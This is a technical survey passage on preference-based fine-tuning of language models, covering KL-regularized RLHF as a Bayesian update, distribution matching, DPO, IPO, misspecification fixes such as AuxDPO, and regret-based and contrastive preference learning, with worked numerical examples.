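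Ziegler and colleagues ran a version of this experiment by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which amounts to a uniform prior, and adjusting it to keep the entropy near 30 nats. The output was gibberish again, with slightly more variety than before. The result shows that the entropy bonus encourages variety without making the text more like language, but not that every reward would fail in this way, because their reward was the review classifier, which wasn't trained to penalize bad grammar. The calculation concerns the optimum, however. A model that starts from pretrained weights and stops early can keep much of its fluency, which may help explain why some methods from 2024 onward could drop the reference.

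In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher does not know what the driver wants and uses a uniform prior to avoid assuming preferences that the data do not support. If the prior already favored motorways, the fitted reward would understate how much the driver likes them. In RLHF, by contrast, the prior contains knowledge of grammar, facts and ordinary ways of answering, and developers want the trained model to keep most of it.

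With a pretrained model as the reference, the implicit reward given by the log-ratio measures what preference training changed. If the reference already gives polite replies almost all the time and training leaves that alone, a polite reply and an otherwise equally good rude one will have the same log-ratio, even if people strongly prefer politeness. Faults in the reference also persist unless the reward penalizes them.

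### Training as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the soft-optimal policy through Bayes' rule, with the reference as prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. We can illustrate this with a judge who accepts a response y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the example with three responses and β = 1, the judge accepts them with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1. If we draw responses from the reference and keep only the accepted ones, we keep about 27% of them, in the proportions 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373. These are the probabilities under the soft-optimal policy, so the policy is the posterior distribution of responses given that the judge accepted.

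Drawing and discarding needs no training, but it becomes slow when few responses are acceptable. Variational inference instead searches a family of distributions, here those that a network can express, for the one closest to the posterior. It does so by raising a lower bound on the log-probability of acceptance:

log P(accept) ≥ E[log P(accept | y)] − KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation is over responses from π. Multiplying the right-hand side by β gives the KL-regularized objective minus the constant r_max, so RLHF and variational inference maximize the same thing. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for whole sequences of states and notes that it is mathematically the same as the basic proof behind variational inference.

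The Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Korbak and colleagues point out that this also separates two kinds of failure. The target may not match what people want, as when the reward model favored misspelled summaries, or training may fail to reach a correct target. More optimization helps only with the second problem and can make the first worse.

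Korbak and colleagues argue for the Bayesian view on the grounds that, without a penalty, the optimal policy collapses onto the highest-scoring text. They list tasks, from translation to code generation, in which researchers had observed a loss of fluency or variety. They also argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation and summarization, where a single best output might seem sufficient, because it measures the model's uncertainty and because the single most likely output is often poor.

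They also argue that divergence minimization must account for the success of RLHF, because reinforcement learning degenerates without it, and it works well without reinforcement learning. The argument is persuasive about fluency, but the divergence is from a target that includes the reward. A policy trained only to stay close to the reference would end up identical to it, whereas people preferred the trained models to their references in all four studies above.

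The weakest part of the Bayesian reading is β, which practitioners choose by trial and error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a labeler prefers the first response. With β = 1, the update multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by the labeler's odds. With β = 0.02, it multiplies them by the fiftieth power of the labeler's odds, as if fifty independent labelers had all agreed. A reward gap of 0.1, which corresponds to a 52.5% preference for the first response, then multiplies the reference model's odds by about 150, and a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 5 × 10²¹.

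Such numbers are hard to defend as a weighing of evidence, and trained models may never get near the corresponding optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward for their review classifier by sampling from the reference and reweighting by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, their policy was still well below this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore gives the policy that training approaches, and how close the model gets depends on when training stops. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings and does not explain why expected reward in RLHF has been observed to rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference.

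### Matching a chosen distribution

In distribution matching, developers first write down a target distribution and then choose a method to approximate it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, compare this approach with reward maximization and place KL control between the two. KL control looks like reward maximization, but it minimizes KL(π‖p), where the target p is the soft-optimal policy.

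The distribution-matching methods minimize KL(p‖π) instead. Both divergences are zero only when π = p, but they penalize different errors. KL(π‖p) is large when the model often writes text that is rare under the target, so a model can keep it fairly low by covering only part of the target well. KL(p‖π) discourages such omissions because it is large when the model rarely writes text that is common under the target. Suppose the target is the reference with all texts containing a curse removed. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so it also gives some to the banned texts, which makes KL(π‖p) infinite. KL(p‖π) remains finite, and training can reduce it.

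KL(p‖π) averages over texts from the target, which nobody can sample directly. One solution is to sample from the model instead and weight each text by P(y)/π(y), where P(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the target before division by Z. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so in the example with β = 1 the weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues subtract the average weight, which is Z = 1.98, so the update lowers the probability of the first response and raises the probabilities of the other two. Subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the average update. In their experiments, this improved stability and let the model learn from fewer samples.

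Updates are very noisy when β is small. At β = 0.1, the third response has a weight of about 485 million, compared with 1 for the first, so an update depends almost entirely on whether the third response is in the sample. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) reduces the noise by sampling from a separate distribution, which it replaces with the current model whenever the model is closer to the target than that distribution is.

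Distribution matching can also impose requirements on a whole body of text, such as that half of a model's biographies mention women. No single biography can satisfy or break this requirement, so Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues argue that a reward for individual texts cannot express it. Suppose that 20% of the reference model's biographies mention women. The distribution that meets the requirement with the smallest KL divergence from the reference is found by multiplying the weight of those biographies by 4 and then normalizing. Their total weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which equals the weight of the other biographies, so each group makes up half of the new distribution.

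That target has the soft-optimal form, with a reward of β log 4 for mentioning women. KL control could therefore reach it too, if someone first worked out the number 4 from the reference's proportions. Distribution matching finds the number from the required average, just as Ziebart and colleagues found the weight on motorway miles from the average in drivers' trips. Here, though, developers chose the average.

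## Direct preference optimization and its closed-form reward, 2023

RLHF fits a reward model to human comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it, which requires the policy to generate text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips both steps. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with the same kind of loss that RLHF uses for the reward model. To do this, it inverts the soft-optimal formula, expressing a reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it.

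### From the formula to a loss

With the prompt x written out, the inverted formula is

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term needs only the probabilities of one response under two models, which are cheap to compute. The second needs a sum over every possible response, which is out of reach for a language model. But the second term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

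r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

The probability that people prefer y₁ is the logistic function of the right-hand side. Rafailov and colleagues put the network they are training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π*, and choose its parameters to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible. Write y_w for the response that people preferred, y_l for the one they rejected, and r̂(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the implicit reward. The DPO loss is

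L = −E[log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l))],

averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. Each comparison needs four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference. The cancellation also works when people rank several responses, under an extension of Bradley-Terry called the Plackett-Luce model.

The table applies the inversion to the three responses used earlier, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, at two temperatures.

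| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Implicit reward of the optimum, β = 1 | −0.684 | 0.316 | 1.316 | 0.684 |
| Implicit reward of the optimum, β = 0.5 | −1.017 | −0.017 | 0.983 | 1.017 |

Neighboring responses differ by exactly 1 in every row, and adding the last column restores the true rewards. Some later papers drop the β or the logarithm from β log Z(x). This error does not affect the loss, because the term cancels, but at β = 0.5, adding back log Z(x) = 2.033 instead of β log Z(x) would give the wrong rewards.

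Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero, every predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If people compare each pair of these responses equally often and choose as Bradley-Terry predicts, the lowest possible loss is 0.510, and only π* reaches it. The loss can't reach zero because people disagree with one another.

### What the theorem on rewards covers

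Rafailov and colleagues proved that a reward written as a log-ratio can express any preferences that a separate reward model could. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ by a quantity f(x) that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and have the same soft-optimal policy. If the reference policy gives every response positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

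Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives that member, since the inverted formula shows that the result is β times a log-ratio. The member is also unique. If two policies π and π′ gave equivalent log-ratio rewards, then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for some f(x) and every y. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so f(x) must be zero.

In the terms used earlier, β log Z(x) is the soft value of the prompt. DPO's implicit reward is the reward minus this soft value, so it is the soft advantage of the whole response.

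The theorem doesn't determine the level of reward for each prompt. Suppose a second prompt has three responses with the same reference probabilities but rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Its implicit rewards at β = 1 are again −0.684, 0.316 and 1.316. Log-ratios can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but they can't show which of two prompts received the better answer. A reward model trained on the same comparisons has the same ambiguity in principle, and developers often resolve it by convention, for example by shifting the average reward to zero.

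The theorem also applies to policies that can assign any probability to any response. It shows that a suitable policy exists, but does not establish whether a given network can represent it, whether training will find it, or how accurately the policy will rank responses that nobody compared. Researchers took up the question of how the reward divides among the tokens of a response in 2024.

### How an update changes the policy

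The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x))].

A training step moves against the gradient. It raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the policy ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training. If the implicit reward of the rejected response is higher by 2, the weight is 0.88, and if it is lower by 2, the weight is 0.12. (The derivation in the paper's appendix has the two responses the wrong way round inside σ. The version in its main text, given here, is correct.)

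With noisy labels, the weights also determine where training stops. When two responses differ by 1 in true reward, people choose the better one 73% of the time. Once the implicit rewards also differ by 1, labels that favor the better response have a weight of 0.27 and contrary labels have a weight of 0.73. The gradients from the two kinds of label then cancel on average, because the smaller weight of the more common labels offsets their greater frequency.

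Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weights. Log-probability has no lower limit, so unlikelihood training can keep lowering it indefinitely. Asked to summarize Reddit posts, a model trained this way wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until the text ended. DPO's weights prevent that collapse by shrinking as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows. But the weights depend only on this gap, so both responses can become less likely while it widens, an effect that later researchers studied closely.

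### The original experiments

The first experiment used film reviews, for which a sentiment classifier could provide the true reward. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 large on IMDb reviews, gave it the first two to eight tokens of 25,000 reviews, and sampled four continuations of each. They used the classifier to label the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs as preferred. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, they recorded the average classifier score and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO had the highest score at every level of divergence. It did better than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

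Rafailov and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO is more efficient than PPO at optimizing their shared objective. The comparison is imperfect because DPO's training data implied a different reward from the scores that PPO received. The classifier always chose the continuation with the higher score, whereas under Bradley-Terry, a continuation with a slightly higher score should win only slightly more than half of the time.

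The summarization experiment started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that others had fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and used the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. (This temperature controls randomness in text generation and is separate from β.) At high sampling temperatures, PPO's results fell to the level of the untuned model, while DPO's declined much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

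The researchers also asked people to compare the two directly, and people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Which method won with GPT-4 as the judge depended on the prompt. GPT-4 chose DPO 47% of the time when asked which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it was closer to human judgment. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

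In the dialogue experiment, the researchers trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. No fine-tuned reference model was available, so they made one by training Pythia on the preferred responses. GPT-4 judged DPO's responses better than the dataset's preferred responses more than half of the time. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to achieve this, and it did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers could not get a public PPO model to beat the untuned Pythia, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO.

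The dialogue results also depend on which qualities GPT-4 favors in a response. In one published example, a user asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. DPO's response wrongly described African Americans as the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time. GPT-4 preferred this response, for its detail, over a short reply that asked what the user wanted to write about.

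The experiments showed that DPO is a workable and much simpler alternative to PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The argument that DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF depends on assumptions about the preferences, the data and the network.

### When one response always wins

DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first released in 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO is equivalent to RLHF under the weaker condition that some finite reward fits the comparisons best. Both methods then lead to the soft-optimal policy for that reward, even if Bradley-Terry describes people's preferences poorly.

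If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring y must be 1. This requires an infinite gap in reward, so no finite reward fits best. The soft-optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty loses its effect as preferences approach certainty.

Small samples often produce unanimous preferences. If 80% of people would prefer y, three annotators will all choose y about 51% of the time, and a single annotator always produces a unanimous result. For a pair with one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, so only the end of training or conflicting evidence from other pairs limits how far the policy moves. RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and the policy closer to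 the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to regularize.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a reward with an upper limit. The reward of a response is the probability p(y ≻ μ) that people prefer it to a response drawn from the distribution μ that produced the data. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also sets out, the optimal policy has the familiar form:

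π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β).

DPO and RLHF effectively use the log-odds that a response is preferred as the reward, and these grow without limit as the preference approaches certainty. IPO instead uses the probability that a response is preferred. Because this probability lies between 0 and 1, IPO's optimum can change the reference odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

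To train on comparisons, let h be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues count each comparison twice, once in each order. In the first order the target for h is 1/β, because the first response won, and in the reverse order it is 0. The sum (h − 1/β)² + h² is smallest halfway between the two targets, so up to a constant and an overall factor the loss is

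(h − 1/(2β))².

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and people always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 100% at every β. IPO's optimum gives it 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1, so β again controls the distance from the reference.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO targets the same gap in implicit reward, 1/2, for every pair. This exaggerates weak preferences and understates strong ones. Labeling each pair several times reduces the problem. If people split 73% to 27% on a pair, for example, its average target is 0.23. But most preference datasets have few labels per pair.

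Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first tested IPO on problems with a handful of actions and no language model. In one, three actions had a clear order and the data contained each pair once. DPO put all its probability on the top action at every β, while IPO did so only when β was small. These tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how often language model training runs long enough for the problem to matter. They also acknowledge that stopping training early limits the problem.

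### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose that the data compare only responses 1 and 2 from the example. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's odds between them are 1.29 to 1, as they are under π*. The loss does not depend on response 3. A policy with probabilities 0.056, 0.044 and 0.900 therefore has the same loss as π*, although its KL divergence from the reference is 1.77, compared with 0.34 for π*. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example for IPO, which has infinitely many solutions when the data leave out a response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that DPO and IPO control the ratio between the two responses in a pair but leave the rest of the policy unconstrained.

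The final probability of response 3 depends on the starting point and the network. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient descent from the reference would end at probabilities of 0.497, 0.386 and 0.117, a reasonable result. In a language model, responses share parameters, so training on one pair can change the probability of text that resembles neither response. RLHF guards against this directly because its penalty applies to whatever the policy generates during training.

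Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that explains the difference in terms of coverage, or how well the data represent the responses a policy might give. To guarantee finding the best policy, DPO and IPO need data that cover the responses of every policy the network could become, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the optimal policy's responses. Covering every possible policy is close to impossible for language models, since a network can concentrate its probability on text that the dataset would almost never contain. Song and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses the DPO loss on the stored comparisons and adds a KL penalty on newly generated text.

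### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The derivation assumes that π_θ can equal π*. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response, so its implicit rewards form a low-dimensional surface within the space of all rewards. If the true reward lies off that surface, the model is misspecified. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved that DPO then finds the reward on the surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which pairs were chosen for comparison.

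Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a uniform reference policy. The trained policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises its probability and lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three.

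We can put numbers on this with β = 10.

| | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, mostly comparing 1 and 3 | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.968 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 1.015 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.050 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 1.017 |

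In the third row, training on accurate preferences has made the policy worse than the reference. More data of the same kind would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Poor coverage is not the cause either, because the reference gives each response a probability of one third. RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate. The reference's KL penalty is zero, so any policy that scores higher on the regularized objective must also have a higher expected reward.

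The shortfall identity implies that RLHF with the true reward picks the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*) among those the network can represent. This KL averages over the policy's own responses, whereas DPO minimizes errors in predicted preferences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Both measures are zero at π*, so the methods agree when the network can represent π* but may differ otherwise.

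Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would not move the RLHF optimum, at least for policies near the reference. In the example, such changes add the same amount to the rewards of responses 1 and 2. The true reward (1, 2, 0) is then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ supplies. The first part corresponds to θ = −0.05, the RLHF solution, whichever pairs are most common in the data.

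They tested AuxDPO by training Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and evaluating it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

The example proves that DPO can fail even with accurate data and perfect training, but its relevance to large models is harder to judge. The theory covers policies close to the reference, which means large β, whereas DPO is commonly run at β = 0.1. A network with billions of parameters is also much less constrained than a one-parameter policy. AuxDPO's extra variables might raise scores partly by absorbing noisy labels, and the benchmark results do not separate that effect from the correction for misspecification.

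### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning, 2025 and 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods using the same code, model family (Qwen 2.5) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The DPO pairs came from the models' own attempts at the problems. The online method was a variant of GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

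| | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| Online GRPO variant | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |

Online training beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters but was slightly behind at 0.5 billion, and Li did not run it at 3 or 7 billion. DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion (14% against 18%) and better at 7 billion. Online training's 8.9-point lead appeared only on the kind of problem used in training. All five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another on harder competition problems and within 0.47 points on general reasoning tests. Li attributes much of the difference on GSM8K to whether models gave answers in the required format. The online runs also had no KL penalty, so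 the experiment compares two practical recipes rather than two ways to reach the same soft-optimal policy.

IPO did better than DPO at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but worse at 7 billion, so its results do not suggest that unlimited rewards were the main problem in these runs. Li also tested 20 versions of the DPO loss, including IPO and the original, with five runs each at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better than the original after correction for the number of tests. With so few runs, however, a gain of several points could go undetected, and one variant that led by 4.1 points still missed the significance threshold.

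The source of the data seems to matter more than the loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared DPO on a fixed dataset with an online version that builds new pairs from the current model's responses during training. Online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and both clearly beat DPO on fixed data. This fits the coverage argument, since fresh samples include the responses the policy has begun to favor. A version that updated the generating model only occasionally came close to the fully online results.

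The ranking does not always hold. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to write plans for an agent that follows instructions. The agent succeeded on 21% of validation tasks with a planner trained by DPO and 18% with one trained by GRPO. The researchers attribute the difference to the planner's job of choosing between candidate plans, which pairwise comparisons match closely.

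## Preferences over regret and contrastive preference learning, 2022 to 2025

DPO learns from comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt. When people judge robots or game characters, they usually compare short clips of behavior, called segments, which can start anywhere and end before the task is over. To apply the Bradley-Terry model to segments, researchers must choose how to score them. Most work before 2022 used the partial return, the sum of the rewards in the segment.

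If the only reward comes from reaching a goal, a segment in which a robot moves toward the goal without arriving has a partial return of zero, and so does one in which it moves away. The partial-return model therefore predicts that people will choose between them at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the model favors the wrong segment. One car speeds toward a brick wall, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. If the first clip stops just before impact, it has the higher partial return, so the model predicts that people are more likely to choose it.

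Knox and colleagues proposed scoring a segment τ by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of optimal behavior:

regret(τ) = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s,a)), summed over the steps of τ.

Here V* and Q* are the ordinary values of reinforcement learning, without an entropy or KL term. Each term is the return lost by taking action a, even if all later actions are optimal. When every action has a certain outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

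regret(τ) = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state)).

For example, suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its destination, so that V* is −5 from five steps away. Moving two steps closer gives a return of −2 and ends where V* is −3, for a regret of 0. Moving two steps farther away also gives a return of −2 but ends where V* is −7, for a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first segment, and the partial-return model predicts 50%.

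The two models predict the same preferences when outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state and finish the task, as complete responses to one prompt do. They can also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket that wins brings a high partial return, but the purchase has positive regret if the ticket costs more than it pays on average.

### The delivery study

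To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move lowers the score by 1 or 2, depending on the road surface. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the game. After practicing, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed workers who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

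They measured how well each model predicted withheld preferences, after fitting one scale factor per model. The regret model predicted better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. Both models left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

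Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. The values of the starting and ending states therefore influenced their choices separately from the rewards they saw.

Knox and colleagues then fitted rewards to the human preferences and computed the best policy for each fitted reward. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model with about 90 preferences or fewer, and both models always did with about 180 or more. They had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which produced policies worse than random movement when those comparisons were left out.

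The workers had learned the rewards in advance and were playing a simple game in which the outcome of every move was certain. In such a game, regret depends only on the rewards received and the change in the value of the van's position. The study therefore can't show whether people were judging the quality of decisions or the quality of outcomes, including future prospects.

### What regret preferences reveal

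Knox and colleagues also proved an identifiability result. If people judge by regret and a researcher has unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, any reward that fits these data as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The proof relies on optimal segments having zero regret and all others having more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state.

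Partial return has no such guarantee. For example, an agent might choose between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that wins w or loses 10 with equal probability. People who always choose the higher partial return rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether w is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if w is more than 10. If their choices were noisy, w could be inferred from the amount of noise. Even then, adding the same constant to the reward of every step wouldn't change preferences between segments of equal length. In a task that ends at a destination, this can change the reward per step from −1 to 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the destination forever.

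The guarantee for regret covers optimal policies but not the reward itself. Potential-based shaping changes Q* and V* by the same amount in each state, so it leaves every regret unchanged. Preferences based on partial return can distinguish a reward from its shaped version, because shaping changes the rewards within a segment. A reward learned from regret preferences may therefore explain behavior in one environment and mispredict it in another, a weakness Rawat and Rust described for rewards estimated from choices.

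### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Standard preference learning fits a function g(s,a) whose sum over a segment predicts people's choices, then treats g as a reward. If people judge by regret, the best-fitting g is the optimal advantage, Q* − V*. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined how much harm it does to treat this advantage as a reward.

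Using the exact advantage as the reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the highest possible total is 0, and an agent achieves it by taking the best action at every step. The optimal policies are also easier to learn with the advantage, because the immediate reward already accounts for the future. In simulations on 100 grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm improved faster with the advantage as its reward than with the true reward.

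A learned advantage g is less safe because its overall level is arbitrary. If g is slightly too high, an agent may be able to collect a positive total by moving in a loop, and it will circle forever. If g is too low, every loop has a negative total and the agent will try to end the task, even when continuing would be better.

The researchers tested this in 1,080 runs with simulated regret preferences, comparing an agent that used g as a reward with one that took the action with the highest g. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task to the training segments partly corrected the level of g.

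Knox and colleagues apply the same analysis to chat models. Developers usually train a model to maximize the score of its current response, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This is odd if the score is a reward, since rewards should be summed over the whole conversation. It makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the response with the highest advantage is the best choice even when later turns matter. But this interpretation requires raters to judge a response by its effect on the rest of the conversation, and experiments in grid worlds can't test whether they do.

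### From regret to a loss on the policy

Regret is difficult to use for learning a reward, because every candidate reward has its own optimal values. Rust had the same problem with bus engines, and Hotz and Miller avoided it by reading differences in value from choice probabilities. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a similar shortcut for preferences. They replaced the ordinary advantage with the soft advantage of the maximum entropy framework, which puts a weight of one on every action. The third of the multi-step equations then becomes

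Q(s,a) − V(s) = β log π*(a|s).

Regret preferences now depend only on the optimal policy. If τ⁺ is the preferred segment and τ⁻ the rejected one, then

P(τ⁺ preferred to τ⁻) = σ(β Σ log π*(a|s) over τ⁺ − β Σ log π*(a|s) over τ⁻).

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) replaces π* with the network π_θ and minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset. The general version can discount later steps, but the main experiments did not. Training needs no reward model, value function or new behavior sampled from the policy.

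Suppose a policy moves toward a goal with probability 0.8 and away with probability 0.2 at every step. At β = 1, two steps toward the goal score 2 log 0.8 = −0.45 and two steps away score 2 log 0.2 = −3.22, so CPL predicts that 94% of people will prefer the first segment. At β = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, CPL predicts only 57% for the same policy. For CPL to predict 94% at β = 0.1, the policy would have to favor moving toward the goal by about a million to one at each step.

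Replacing the ordinary advantage with the soft one also changes what regret means. If two actions are equally good and all others are much worse, both good actions have zero ordinary regret. The soft-optimal policy gives each a probability of one half, so each has a soft advantage of β log ½, or −0.69β. A segment with many such choices therefore scores lower than one with a single good action at each step, even if both are optimal. The delivery study used ordinary regret, so it supports CPL's preference model only indirectly.

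### Why normalization matters

A function A(s,a) is a soft-optimal advantage only if exp(A(s,a)/β) sums to one over the actions in every state. Training a network to output advantages and deriving a policy from them afterwards would require enforcing this condition, which is hard when there are many actions. A policy satisfies it automatically, because its probabilities sum to one. Normalization also removes the arbitrary constant that caused the loops, since adding a nonzero constant to β log π would make the probabilities sum to something other than one.

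Hejna and colleagues use this to prove that whatever policy CPL learns, β log π is the optimal soft advantage for some reward, such as β log π itself. This consistency proposition rules out advantages that contradict one another, but it doesn't show that the reward is the one people have in mind. It also applies to an untrained network because, as noted at the start, almost any policy is soft-optimal for some reward.

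A separate theorem shows that CPL recovers π* if people's preferences follow the soft regret model and the data include unlimited comparisons of all segments. Matching every preference probability determines each segment's total advantage up to a shared constant. Because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, summing over the possible last actions gives the same equation for segments one step shorter. Repeating this removes the constant and leaves the advantage of each action.

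DPO is the special case of CPL in which both segments consist of one step from the same state. There is no later value, so each advantage is r(s,a) − V(s). V(s) cancels in the comparison, which leaves the Bradley-Terry model applied to rewards. If the objective includes a reference policy, the advantage is β log(π*/π_ref) and the CPL loss becomes the DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues also gave the multi-step version, which sums log-ratios over a segment. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) built on that version in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adding labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe.

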